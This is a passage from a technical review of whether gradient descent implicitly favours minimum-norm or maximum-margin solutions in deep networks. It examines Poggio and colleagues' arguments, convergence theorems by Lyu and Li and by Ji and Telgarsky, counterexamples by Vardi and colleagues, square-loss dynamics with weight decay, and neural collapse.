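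Hyperbolic systems have the same problem. The equations w′ = −w and w′ = −(w − 100) are conjugate through a shift by 100, yet one settles at 0 and the other at 100. The map in the Hartman–Grobman theorem sends W* to the origin, however large W* is. The conjugacy that Poggio and colleagues construct also distorts distances, because it raises each coordinate to the power of a ratio of eigenvalues. With eigenvalues 1 and 3, it sends 2 to 8. The theorem can establish that nearby trajectories approach the equilibrium, but not how large the weights are there.

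The June memo says that the minimum norm is "in terms of these new local parameters". If these parameters are displacements from W*, a small norm means only that the weights stay close to W*, which may itself have a large norm.

The second problem is the order of limits. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(x² + y²) to the system above gives y′ = −λy, so y(t) = y₀e^(−λt). The system ends at the origin for every λ > 0, but y never changes if λ = 0. A smaller penalty takes longer to act. The time y takes to fall to a tenth of its starting value is about 2,300 if λ = 0.001, and 2.3 million if λ = 10⁻⁶. Letting training time go to infinity and then λ go to zero gives the minimum norm, but ordinary training without a penalty sets λ to zero first, so y stays at y₀.

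The two-weight ReLU network behaves the same way. With no penalty, gradient flow under the square loss leaves the interpolant (2, 0.5) where it is. With a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²), the difference w₁² − w₂² decays like e^(−4λt), and the weights move along the valley to a point near (1, 1). The January memo describes the penalty as turning the flat valley into a bowl centred on W*, but in this example the bottom of the bowl is near (1, 1), not where training stopped.

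Poggio and colleagues argue that, for exponential-type losses, the dynamics near the solution remain qualitatively the same as the penalty λ goes to zero. A model with a single weight is a counterexample. With one training example x = 1, the penalised flow is w′ = e^(−w) − λw, which settles at about 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and 11.4 for λ = 10⁻⁶. With λ = 0 there is no equilibrium and w grows without limit. A conjugacy maps equilibria to equilibria, so the unpenalised flow is not conjugate to any penalised flow.

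Nor does the penalty always make the equilibrium hyperbolic. Take two hidden units with positive incoming weights u = (u₁, u₂) and outgoing weights v = (v₁, v₂), and again one example x = 1 with target 1. The penalised loss is

(u·v − 1)² + λ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²).

For λ below 1, its minimisers are all the points with u = v and ‖u‖² = 1 − λ, which form an arc. Moving along the arc changes how much each hidden unit contributes but not the function or the norm, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for every such λ. The June memo's formula does not give this zero eigenvalue for the square loss because it assumes that the network still fits the data exactly. The penalty makes the fit slightly inexact, which adds a term to the Hessian that exactly cancels the penalty's contribution along the arc. The minimisers also form an arc under the exponential loss. Overparameterised networks normally have spare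 hidden units, so this case is not unusual.

The penalised system favours small weights only because the penalty increases with their size. The argument therefore gives some support to a claim about training with weight decay, but the puzzle is about training without it. The conclusion for exponential-type losses could still be true. It holds for linear models, as Soudry and colleagues proved by following the weights directly.

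### The perturbation experiment

Poggio and colleagues also tested the picture of flat valleys on a real network. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using full gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss without weight decay or data augmentation. It reached zero training error after roughly 1,800 epochs. They then added Gaussian noise to each layer every 100 epochs, with a standard deviation a quarter of that of the layer's weights. In the June memo's version, they stopped adding noise after 7,500 epochs, which allows for nearly 60 additions, and ran a control without noise.

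After each dose of noise, gradient descent brought the training loss back to its original level, but the norm of the weights and the test loss rose from dose to dose. One would expect this in a flat valley, where descent corrects the part of the noise that worsens the fit to the training data and leaves the rest.

Poggio and colleagues predicted that in a linear model the norm of the uncorrected part would grow like the square root of the number of doses of noise, because independent random steps in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and their squared lengths add up. As a linear comparison, they fitted a polynomial of degree 30 to 9 points on a sine curve. The polynomial has 31 coefficients, so 22 directions do not affect the fit. They added noise of standard deviation 0.6 every 4,000 steps for 250,000 steps, which gives 62 doses. The predicted norm of the uncorrected part at the end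 is therefore about √(62 × 22 × 0.36), or 22. They judged the deep network's behaviour similar to the linear model's.

The experiment is good evidence that a deep network has many interpolants close together and that they differ in test loss, which supports premise 1. It is much weaker evidence that a larger norm *causes* the higher test loss, because random noise can damage what the network has learned as well as increase the norm of its weights. Scaling each layer back to its original norm after each addition of noise would have helped to separate the two effects.

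The norm is also hard to interpret in this network. Poggio and colleagues kept batch normalisation in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which rescales each unit's input to a standard size across a batch of examples. Multiplying the weights that feed such a unit by a positive number leaves the network's output essentially unchanged, so a larger norm in those layers need not mean a more complex function or a smaller margin.

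Most importantly, the experiment does not test whether undisturbed training selects the minimum norm. The June memo derives its predictions for the square loss, under which noise in flat directions never decays, and applies them to cross-entropy with the caveat that the weights also grow without noise. Under cross-entropy, the theory implies that the noise eventually disappears from the direction of the weights. In linear models this happens only logarithmically, so 100 epochs between doses of noise would be far too short to see it.

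A later experiment in *Theory III* addresses the question more directly. Banburski, Poggio and colleagues trained a similar network without batch normalisation on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, waited until its margin had almost stopped growing, and then perturbed each weight in proportion to its gradient. They repeated this several times, and the network jumped between minima but eventually came back to the same support vector, the training picture with the smallest margin. This suggests that training has some preference among nearby solutions, but does not show that the preferred solution has the largest margin available. The test was also small, since it used a single network and so few pictures.

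### The replacement of the early memos

*Theory III* opens with a footnote stating that it replaces the previous versions. It drops the Hartman–Grobman theorem and instead follows the normalised weights V_k through training, as described in "Exponential-type losses: how the normalised weights evolve". It also withdraws the claim on which the 2018 proof depended, and now says it is "difficult to state" whether the critical points of the normalised flow are hyperbolic for nonlinear networks with several layers. For the unnormalised weights, it finds that every eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to zero as the weights go to infinity, whereas a hyperbolic minimum has no zero eigenvalues.

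The August 2019 memo, *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, describes itself as a guide to the "main surviving results" of five earlier memos, including the two from 2018 (numbers 73 and 90). Linearisation is not among those results. Poggio, Banburski and Liao still use the degeneracy of the minima, but now to argue that the noise in stochastic gradient descent favours the most degenerate minima and hence the global ones. To explain generalisation, they rely instead on an implicit unit-norm constraint on the directions of the weights.

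The role of the ReLU also changed. The Hartman–Grobman theorem requires smooth functions, and a ReLU has a corner, so the 2018 memos had proposed replacing it with a polynomial, of degree 10 in the January simulations. Poggio and colleagues found that the polynomial networks performed much like the originals and concluded that homogeneity played no significant role. But the equivalence between minimum norm and maximum margin depends on homogeneity, which is lost when the polynomial replaces the ReLU. By August 2019, *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* listed the homogeneity of ReLU networks among the properties behind the success of deep learning.

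## Exponential-type losses: how the normalised weights evolve

The argument that replaced linearisation in 2019 is based on how the direction of the weights changes during training. Only the direction matters for classification (premise 2), so Poggio's group split each layer's weights into a size and a direction and studied the direction as the size grows. They derived the right equations but did not establish where the direction ends up. Independent theorems from 2019 and 2020 show that under gradient flow it converges to a KKT point of the margin problem. Such a point need not have the maximum margin, and convergence can take far longer than any real training run.

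### Splitting the weights into size and direction

Gradient flow on the exponential loss L = Σₙ e^(−yₙ f_W(xₙ)) changes the weights of layer k at the rate

dW_k/dt = Σₙ e^(−yₙ f_W(xₙ)) yₙ ∂f_W(xₙ)/∂W_k.

Treat W_k as one long vector and write it as ρ_k V_k, where V_k has length 1. The chain rule then gives

dρ_k/dt = V_kᵀ dW_k/dt and dV_k/dt = (1/ρ_k) S_k dW_k/dt, with S_k = I − V_k V_kᵀ.

The matrix S_k is a projector that removes the part of a vector along V_k. If V_k = (1, 0) and the weights move with velocity (3, 4), their norm grows at rate 3, and S_k leaves (0, 4), the part that changes their direction. V_k therefore stays on the unit sphere.

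The output is proportional to the size of each layer's weights, so the inner product of W_k with ∂f_W/∂W_k equals f_W. Writing mₙ = yₙ f_V(xₙ) for the normalised margin of example n, one gets

dρ_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k) Σₙ e^(−ρmₙ) mₙ,

dV_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k²) Σₙ e^(−ρmₙ) yₙ (∂f_V(xₙ)/∂V_k − V_k f_V(xₙ)).

Poggio and colleagues locate the hidden complexity control here, arguing that ordinary gradient descent satisfies a unit-norm constraint on V_k without anyone imposing it. But S_k appears whenever one writes a moving vector as a length times a direction, even under the square loss or if the weights moved up the gradient. A unit vector stays on the unit sphere by definition, so the constraint alone cannot favour one interpolant over another. Any such bias must come from the forces along the sphere, which depend on the loss.

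*Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* repeats the calculation for non-Euclidean norms, such as the sum of absolute values, and finds that ordinary descent then differs from descent under the corresponding constraint. V_k stops turning when the gradient is parallel to the weights, which is the condition for an optimum under a Euclidean constraint but generally not under others. Optimisers other than gradient descent may favour other norms.

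### Comparison with weight normalisation

Weight normalisation, a technique that Salimans and Kingma introduced in 2016, trains the size and direction of each layer as separate variables. If the direction vector starts with length 1, it keeps that length and obeys

dV_k/dt = ρ_k S_k dW_k/dt.

Ordinary descent has 1/ρ_k in place of ρ_k, so at the same weights, weight normalisation turns the direction ρ_k² times as fast. But both methods have the same stationary points.

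The factor can make a large difference. Take a linear model and a single training example of length 1 with label +1, and let φ be the angle between the weights and the example, so that the best direction is φ = 0. Dividing the equation for φ by the equation for ρ shows that sin φ shrinks like 1/ρ under ordinary descent and like e^(−ρ²/2) under weight normalisation. If both start at φ = 45 degrees with ρ = 1, then by the time ρ reaches 5, φ is still about 8 degrees under ordinary descent but only about 0.0002 degrees under weight normalisation.

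Since ρ grows like log t in this model, the errors shrink like 1/log t and t^(−½ log t). Experiments in *Theory III* on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, matched both rates with one training example. With all the examples, the fits were worse, and 1/log t fit weight normalisation much better than the faster rate did. The large speed-up may therefore be specific to the one-example case.

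### From growing weights to a margin condition

Multiplying the equation for ρ_k by 2ρ_k, and writing qₙ = yₙ f_W(xₙ) = ρmₙ for the unnormalised margin, gives

dρ_k²/dt = 2 Σₙ qₙ e^(−qₙ).

The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so the difference between the squared norms of two layers never changes. If two layers start with norms 1 and 3, then when the first reaches 10 the second is at 10.4. The ratio of the norms therefore approaches 1 as they grow, and the smallest sum of squared weights requires equal layer norms.

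The equation also shows that the weights grow without limit once the loss has fallen below 1. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so every e^(−qₙ) stays below a fixed number less than 1, and every qₙ stays above a fixed positive number. If the layer norms were bounded, the qₙ would be bounded too, and the right-hand side would stay above some positive constant. ρ_k² would then grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the norms are bounded.

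As in linear models, the examples with the smallest margins take over as the weights grow. One whose normalised margin exceeds the smallest by Δ has a relative weight of e^(−ρΔ) in the equation for V_k. Poggio and colleagues let ρ go to infinity and keep only the example x* with the smallest margin. The direction then stops turning when

∂f_V(x*)/∂V_k = V_k f_V(x*) for every layer k.

They also show that the margin of x* cannot fall once x* dominates. The margin's rate of change is a sum over layers, in which each term is a positive factor times ‖∂f_V(x*)/∂V_k‖² − f_V(x*)². Each difference is non-negative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In one of their experiments with two classes, the network fitted the training data by epoch 3 and its margin never fell after that. The example with the smallest margin changed three times before settling.

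Keeping a single example is not generally correct, because the gaps Δ can shrink while ρ grows. Take a linear model with the examples (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), both labelled +1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), where both have margin 1. The condition for the first example alone would point the weights along (1, 0.5), but there the second example has the smaller margin, 0.67 against 1.12. Training instead converges to the direction (1, 0), where both examples contribute equally to the gradient. The correct condition uses a sum over all the examples that tie for the smallest margin, with non-negative coefficients. *Theory III* allows for such ties and acknowledges that a single margin value may never dominate the loss during a finite training run.

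The corrected stationarity condition is the KKT condition for minimising the norm of the weights subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example. Every margin maximiser satisfies it, but in a deep network, points that do not maximise the margin can satisfy it too.

Poggio and colleagues give a further argument to close this gap. They hold ρ fixed, note that the loss then has a minimum over the unit spheres, and let ρ go to infinity. The minimisers do approach the maximum margin. If one direction has margin η₁ and another has a smaller margin η₂, the first has the lower loss once ρ exceeds ln N/(η₁ − η₂), where N is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples and margins that differ by 0.01, that threshold is about 1,080. However, the argument concerns the *global* minimiser at each ρ, which gradient flow need not find, and ρ keeps growing while the direction is still turning. In the one-example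 model, the minimiser is at angle 0 for every ρ, yet ordinary descent is still 8 degrees from it at ρ = 5.

The 2020 paper also states that the stationary points satisfy the "necessary and sufficient conditions for a minimum". The supporting calculation in *Theory III* shows positive curvature in the direction of V_k itself. That direction is perpendicular to the sphere, so V_k cannot move along it. Whether the point is a minimum depends on the curvature *along* the sphere, which remains unknown. Elsewhere Poggio and colleagues say only that the stationary points are "likely" to be minima. They also assume convergence in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, where the result is stated for the case "if the dynamics converges".

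### The theorems on convergence

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, avoided the assumption that one example dominates. They collected all the weights of a K-layer network into one vector θ and defined a smoothed margin,

γ̃ = ln(1/L) / ‖θ‖^K.

It differs from minₙ qₙ/‖θ‖^K by at most (ln N)/‖θ‖^K, which goes to zero as the weights grow. Dividing by ‖θ‖^K instead of ρ makes little difference here, because the layers become balanced and ‖θ‖^K is then a constant multiple of ρ.

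The proof that γ̃ never falls splits the velocity of θ into a radial speed r, at which the weights grow, and a sideways speed s, at which their direction changes. Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate r² + s², so

d(ln γ̃)/dt = (r² + s²)/(L ln(1/L)) − Kr/‖θ‖.

Homogeneity gives ‖θ‖r = K Σₙ qₙ e^(−qₙ), which is at least K L ln(1/L). Substituting this bound into the first term cancels the radial part and leaves

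d(ln γ̃)/dt ≥ K s²/(‖θ‖r) ≥ 0.

Any change of direction therefore raises the smoothed margin. Lyu and Li note that *Theory III* splits the flow in a similar way. They also prove that if the direction converges along some sequence of times, its limit is the direction of a KKT point.

This left open whether the direction of the weights converges. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from standard layers. Such networks belong to a class of functions that cannot oscillate indefinitely, and the path the direction traces on the sphere has finite length.

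Together the two papers establish the following. Take a linear or ReLU network without biases or skip connections (links that bypass layers), and train it by gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss. If the total training loss ever falls below 1 for the exponential loss, or ln 2 for the logistic loss, then the loss tends to zero, the norm of the weights tends to infinity, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of

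minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙ f(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network's width, the data distribution or the initialisation, but its threshold is strict because it applies to the loss *summed* over all examples. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average loss must fall below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs ended with a training loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. If that figure is an average per image, the run stopped before the guarantee applied. The threshold is only a sufficient condition, so the margin may well start to grow earlier.

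Lyu and Li also proved a version of the theorem for finite step sizes, but it requires a smooth network and so excludes ReLU. Experiments suggest that the behaviour extends beyond the theorem. In Lyu and Li's tests on MNIST, the margin also grew in a convolutional network with biases trained with SGD. Ji and Telgarsky saw the margins of the CIFAR-10 training images settle in a DenseNet, which has both biases and skip connections. They plotted the margins against the logarithm of the loss rather than training time, so the plot does not show how long settling takes.

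### KKT points that do not maximise the margin

A KKT point can be a poor solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and a ReLU network with two hidden units. Suppose the first unit is initially active on both points and has a positive outgoing weight, while the second is active on neither. The second unit then has zero gradient and never changes, so the first fits both points by itself. After rescaling to margin 1, the first unit's incoming weights are (0, 2) and its outgoing weight is 2, so the sum of squares is 8.

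Giving each unit one point to fit would lower the sum of squares to 3.9 and roughly double the normalised margin, from 0.25 to 0.52. The solution with one unit is not even a local optimum. If the second unit supplied a small part ε of the output on the first point, its weights would add about 1.9ε to the sum of squares, but the first unit could then shrink, which would subtract about 4ε. Gradient flow never makes this improvement because the second unit stays inactive.

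Vardi and colleagues point out that this start has a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation. For these two points, the probability is about 0.6% if the incoming weights are equally likely to point in any direction, counting both ways of assigning the roles to the units. They also show that the solution can be arbitrarily far from optimal if the two points lie in nearly opposite directions, but the start then becomes rarer. With (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the sum of squares is 50 times the optimum, and the probability is about one in 100,000. The example disproves any general guarantee of maximum margin, but it does not show that real networks often end at such points.

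Vardi and colleagues also worked out when stronger guarantees hold:

| Network | Condition at the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | None | Global optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, fully connected | None | KKT point, possibly not a local optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights | Non-zero input to every hidden unit on every example | Local optimum, possibly not global |
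| ReLU, two layers, convolutional | Same | KKT point, possibly not a local optimum |
| ReLU, three or more layers | Same | KKT point, possibly not a local optimum |

The condition in the last three rows fails if any unit stays inactive on all the training data, because its weights stop changing and become negligible relative to the others. So only linear networks are guaranteed to reach a global optimum. Deep ReLU networks, which are the subject of the MIT argument, are not guaranteed to reach even a local one.

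Some of the counterexamples are fragile, however. The three-layer one uses a diagonal network, in which each hidden unit receives input from only one unit below, and a single example, (1, 1). All the weights start equal, so the two paths through the network remain equal. The sum of squared weights is then 3.78, whereas using one path alone would give 3. But if one path starts with slightly larger weights than the other, the ratio between them grows, so a random start would be unlikely to end at the symmetric point. Vardi and colleagues make no claim about how likely the bad starting points are, except in the two-unit example.

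Very wide two-layer networks can avoid this problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) studies them in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. If the initial units cover every direction and training converges, it converges to a *global* margin maximiser. The margin is measured relative to the function's variation norm, which amounts to the smallest sum of squared weights, including biases, with which such a network can represent the function. Two-unit networks can get stuck because they have no unit that is active on just one of the points, but a network with units in every direction always has such units.

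This is the strongest support for premise 3 in a nonlinear network, but Chizat and Bach assume convergence without proving it. Their proof requires a differentiable activation, such as the squared ReLU, so it does not strictly cover the ordinary ReLU. It also gives no bound on the number of units or the training time, and it relies on a property specific to two-layer networks.

### Several margin maximisers

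Even if training always reached a local margin maximiser, the test error would depend on which one it reached, because a deep network has several. Poggio and colleagues call finding the conditions that lead to the best one "an important open problem". They also describe the maximum-margin solutions as independent of the initial conditions. These statements can both be true if the set of maximisers depends only on the data and the architecture, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

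A corollary by Lyu and Li helps explain why there are so many. At the limit, the trained weights point in the maximum-margin direction for a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output on each example with respect to all the weights. (For ReLU networks, this requires choosing suitable gradients at the corners.) These gradients are the "virtual" data of the 2018 memos, and here the comparison with a linear model is exact. But the virtual data depend on the trained network, so two runs can learn different features and each maximise the margin for its own.

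This weakens the explanation of generalisation. If the solutions differ in margin, the theory must explain why training reaches one with a large margin. If they have similar margins but different test errors, something other than the margin determines how well they predict. *Theory III* responds that normalisation during training still controls the norm, and hence a bound on the error, even when training does not reach the best solution. The strength of this response depends on how tight the bound is, and *Theory III* acknowledges that its form of complexity control "does not explain" good performance when the weights far outnumber the examples.

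### How long convergence takes

Lyu and Li derived that the norm of all the weights grows very slowly, like (log t)^(1/K). In a five-layer network, it increases by only about 15% between time 1,000 and time one million. *Theory III* reports that the product norm ρ grows faster than logarithmically in deep networks, but Lyu and Li's rates imply that the difference is slight, because ρ remains of order log t.

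The starting weights therefore take a very long time to fade. In the two-unit example, suppose the inactive unit's weights have total norm 1. They become negligible only relative to the other unit's growing weights, and their share of the total norm would not fall to 1% until a training time of around 10⁵⁴⁰.

Lyu and Li trained on MNIST with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and found a normalised margin of only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. With a schedule that raises the learning rate as the loss falls, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, nearly seven times as large, and the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ by epoch 9,000. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴, so ordinary software would round such a loss to zero and training would stop. Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, concede that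 margin maximisation can require "very long times and unreasonably high precision" to have a significant practical effect.

One could reply that training need not reach the limit, because the smoothed margin already rises before then. Lyu and Li report that longer training made their networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the images, on both training and test data. This is good evidence that margin growth can have practical effects, but it concerns robustness, not ordinary test error.

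The theory describes training after the network has fitted every example, and *Theory III* acknowledges that an analysis of the earlier phase "is lacking". But in the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, nearly all the improvement in validation error came in that earlier phase, so the slow growth of the margin after fitting could explain at most a small part of that improvement.

### Dependence on the starting weights

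Poggio and Liao also concede that margin maximisation "cannot explain" the evidence that the outcome of cross-entropy training depends on initialisation. In *Theory III*, Banburski and colleagues had already asked a related question, whether their equations could account for the tendency of networks that start with large weights to behave like linear models and predict less well.

The theorems do not rule out such dependence on initialisation. Different starting weights can lead to different KKT points, and after a realistic training time the starting weights can still make up a substantial part of the final ones. Chizat and Bach note that initialisation retains some influence even in infinitely wide two-layer networks. This dependence does undermine the explanation. If initialisation affects which solution training reaches, and the solutions differ in test error, then a tendency towards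 *some* KKT point cannot by itself explain why the network predicts well.

Poggio and Liao gave this as one of two reasons for turning to the square loss. The other was that networks trained with the square loss also classify well, even though it does not drive the weights to infinity.

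## Square loss: the roles of weight decay and small initial weights

In February 2020 Poggio and colleagues conjectured that networks with more than two layers do not converge to minimum-norm solutions under the square loss, because they had found no mechanism as robust as the one for exponential-type losses. Less than a year later they argued that such networks can reach the minimum norm if training includes normalisation and weight decay. Without weight decay, their argument depends on starting from small weights, and its main steps remain assumptions. A theorem about single ReLU neurons also rules out any exact and general version of this argument.

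### The reversal

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained the same networks with both losses on 28 tasks in language, speech recognition and vision, and averaged the results over five random initialisations. Networks trained with the square loss were at least as accurate on 22 of the tasks. For the square loss, they kept settings that earlier work had tuned for cross-entropy, changing only the learning rate and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, the scaling of the loss.

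Most of the differences were small. One of the larger ones was in speech recognition, where a network trained on 100 hours of audio books had a word error rate of 9.8% with the square loss and 10.6% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was clearly better in only one vision architecture. In most tasks, results also varied less between random starts with the square loss.

These results concern accuracy, not norms. Hui and Belkin stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, so their networks may not have interpolated the training data. But the results still posed a problem for an explanation that relies on weights growing without limit, because the square loss does not cause such growth.

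### Small norm and large margin at an interpolant

Poggio and Liao published the first version of the new account in January 2021. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* (Xu, Rangamani and colleagues, 2023), which Poggio co-wrote, gives the fullest version. The account starts from the fact that, with labels of +1 and −1, an interpolant satisfies ρ f_V(xₙ) = yₙ for every training example. Multiplying both sides by yₙ gives ρmₙ = 1, where mₙ is again the normalised margin of example n. Every example therefore has the same margin, 1/ρ, so interpolants with a smaller product norm have a larger margin.

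Xu and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to separate two classes. The largest margins were about 0.002, so fitting the labels required a ρ of about 500. The margins are this small because the inputs have length at most 1 and layers of norm 1 can only shrink them.

The identity does not make the minimum-norm interpolant a maximum-margin classifier. At best, training with the square loss finds the largest margin that all the examples can share, while the maximum-margin classifier may give them unequal margins. In the earlier linear example with the points (1, 0) and (3, 1), least squares had a margin of 0.45 and the SVM a margin of 1. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem by Muthukumar and colleagues that the two solutions are equivalent for linear models, but Hui and Belkin describe it more narrowly, as holding in "certain overparameterized regimes".

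### The equation for ρ

The model keeps the weight matrix V_k of every layer at norm 1, as weight normalisation does, and leaves a single free scale ρ at the top of the network. Weight decay acts only on this scale. Write μ for the mean of the margins mₙ and M for the mean of their squares. Since yₙ² = 1, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ (1 − ρmₙ)² + λρ² = 1 − 2ρμ + ρ²(M + λ).

Gradient flow changes ρ at the rate −∂L/∂ρ, so

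dρ/dt = 2μ − 2ρ(M + λ),

which is zero at

ρ_eq = μ/(M + λ).

The scale grows when it is below ρ_eq and shrinks when it is above. As the directions V_k turn, μ and M change, and so does ρ_eq. If all the margins are equal, M = μ² and the network's output on each training example, times that example's label, settles at μ²/(μ² + λ). This is slightly below 1 when λ is much smaller than μ². Xu and colleagues call this quasi-interpolation.

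That condition on λ is strict. Margins of 0.002 give μ² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, but the experiments used λ = 0.001. With this λ, the formula gives ρ_eq ≈ 2 and outputs of about 0.004. A network with ρ = 500 would have a penalty of 250, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Xu and colleagues still report fitting the labels with this setting, so the λ in the equation cannot be on the same scale as the λ in the experiments.

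The discrepancy may come from averaging the loss over the examples instead of summing it. Poggio and Liao used the sum, which gives ρ_eq ≈ 488 for 10,000 examples and λ = 0.001. An earlier version of the 2023 paper, *Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss* (Xu, Rangamani and colleagues, 2022), presents the two formulas as equal, but they are equal only if λ is rescaled by the number of examples.

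Substituting ρ_eq into the loss shows what the penalty favours. Writing σ² = M − μ² for the variance of the margins, one gets

L = (σ² + λ)/(μ² + σ² + λ).

For small λ, this is lowest when the margins are nearly equal and as large as possible, so the global minimum of the penalised loss is close to the minimum-norm interpolant. But gradient flow may not find the global minimum, and the group's claims became more cautious. In 2021 Poggio and Liao expected convergence to "the absolute minimum norm". In 2023 Xu and colleagues wrote in a figure caption that weight decay favours small ρ but "does not guarantee convergence to the minimum ρ solution".

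### Small and large starting weights

Without weight decay, every interpolant has zero loss and gradient flow stops at whichever one it reaches. Xu and colleagues argue that the starting scale determines which one it reaches. If the largest shared margin is 0.002, no interpolant has ρ below 500. A network that starts with ρ near zero and a positive mean margin has to grow, and the first interpolants it can reach are those with the smallest norm. A network that starts at ρ = 5,000 needs margins of only 0.0002, which many more directions provide, so there is probably an interpolant close to where it started.

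A linear model with one training example shows both cases. The example has length 0.002 and label +1, and φ is the angle between it and the weights, so the margin is 0.002 cos φ. Dividing the equation for φ by the equation for ρ shows that sin φ · e^(ρ²/2) stays constant during training. If φ starts at 45 degrees and ρ starts at 1, ρ must grow to at least 500, and φ is practically zero long before then. Training therefore ends at the minimum norm, with a margin of 0.002.

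If ρ starts at 1,000 instead, the initial output is 1.41, which is too high. The flow corrects this almost entirely by turning the weights away from the example, to 60 degrees, so training ends with ρ still near 1,000 and half the possible margin. Any weight decay removes this end point, because with λ > 0 the only equilibrium with a positive margin is at φ = 0.

A small initial ρ is not always enough, even in this model. If the example has length 1, ρ only has to grow to about 1. The direction turns at a speed proportional to ρ, so it turns little before the model fits the example, and training from a tiny ρ ends 23 degrees from the example's direction, with ρ ≈ 1.09. Ordinary gradient descent from the same start would get much closer to the minimum, because it turns the direction fastest when the weights are small. A small start therefore brings the normalised model close to the minimum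 only if ρ has to grow a lot, as it did in the CIFAR-10 networks.

For deep networks, the argument that small-norm interpolants come first has several gaps. Xu and colleagues assume that training converges to zero loss and that it gets past saddle points and poor local minima, either through the noise in stochastic gradient descent or by restarting. The mean margin must also be positive early on, which they put at a 50% chance if the initial outputs are random with mean zero. Most importantly, nothing guarantees that the layers point in the right directions when ρ reaches 500. If they don't, ρ can grow past the smallest interpolants and stop at a larger one.

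They prove a weaker statement about how ρ can move. Combining the loss with the equation for ρ gives L = 1 − ρ(μ + ½ dρ/dt). Gradient flow never raises the loss, so if ρ starts to fall, the mean margin μ must rise. This limits how long ρ can shrink but doesn't give an upper bound on ρ.

ρ can grow even when it starts above the smallest value that allows interpolation, although Xu and colleagues write that it always falls in this case. By their own equation, the sign of dρ/dt depends on the current margins. If ρ = 1,000 and every margin is 0.0005, the outputs are half as large as they should be, so ρ grows.

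The experiments agree with the broad picture. Xu and colleagues trained their six-layer network ten times from each of several initial scales between 0.8 and 1.5. Without weight decay, the final margin was nearly uniform across the training images within each run but differed between runs, and the margins were smaller than with weight decay. Poggio and Liao had earlier found the same dependence on initialisation with batch normalisation and no weight decay, though they show only single runs. "Does the norm predict test error? The measurements" covers how ρ related to test accuracy in the 2023 runs.

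### How weight decay moves the weights

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analysed training with weak weight decay. Their penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², applies to all the weights, not to ρ alone. In the limit of small λ, training has two phases. The weights first follow the unpenalised flow to its solution. Then, over a time of order 1/λ, they drift along the surface of equally good solutions in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

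The second phase never begins if λ is exactly zero, which makes precise the problem with the order of limits in the 2018 proof. Boursier and colleagues use the drift to explain grokking, in which test error improves long after the network has fitted the training data. They know of no way for grokking to occur in regression without weight decay.

The theorem requires a smooth loss and a smooth surface of minima, so it does not strictly cover ReLU networks. It also requires the unpenalised weights to stay bounded, which excludes exponential-type losses on separable data. The drift starts where the first phase ended and lowers the norm from there, so it may stop at a local minimum of the norm.

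The second phase can be long. In the usual implementation, with a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.03, a weight that nothing else changes takes about 33,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. The 2023 experiments trained for 1,000 epochs on 10,000 pictures in batches of 128, which takes about 79,000 steps. Weight decay therefore had enough time to affect the outcome, but it would have had much less effect in a run of 100 epochs.

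### Neural collapse

The model also predicts neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the last hidden layer produces almost the same features for every picture in a class, and the class averages lie at equal distances from their common mean, with equal angles between them. Xu and colleagues derive this from equal margins. They also predict it for random labels, which experiments confirmed, so collapse is not evidence of good generalisation. Their proof assumes that training has converged and that the network is expressive enough to give every example the largest possible margin, although they call it free of assumptions. Most other proofs treat the last-layer features as free variables. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, avoid this and need no weight decay. They prove that a two-layer ReLU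 network trained from small weights on cross-entropy-type losses collapses each class to a single *direction*, if inputs from the same class are positively correlated and inputs from different classes negatively correlated. For deeper networks with weight decay, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, prove that collapse in the hidden layers is globally optimal under certain constraints. They also show that a path of decreasing loss leads from almost every interpolant to collapse, but not that gradient descent follows it. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) proves, for a simplified model with fixed features, that descent using only the signs of the gradient can reach collapse when weight decay is part of the gradient. Applying weight decay as a separate step, as the optimiser AdamW does,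 provably prevents collapse, according to the review of earlier work in Rupa's *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026).

### The theorem of Vardi and Shamir

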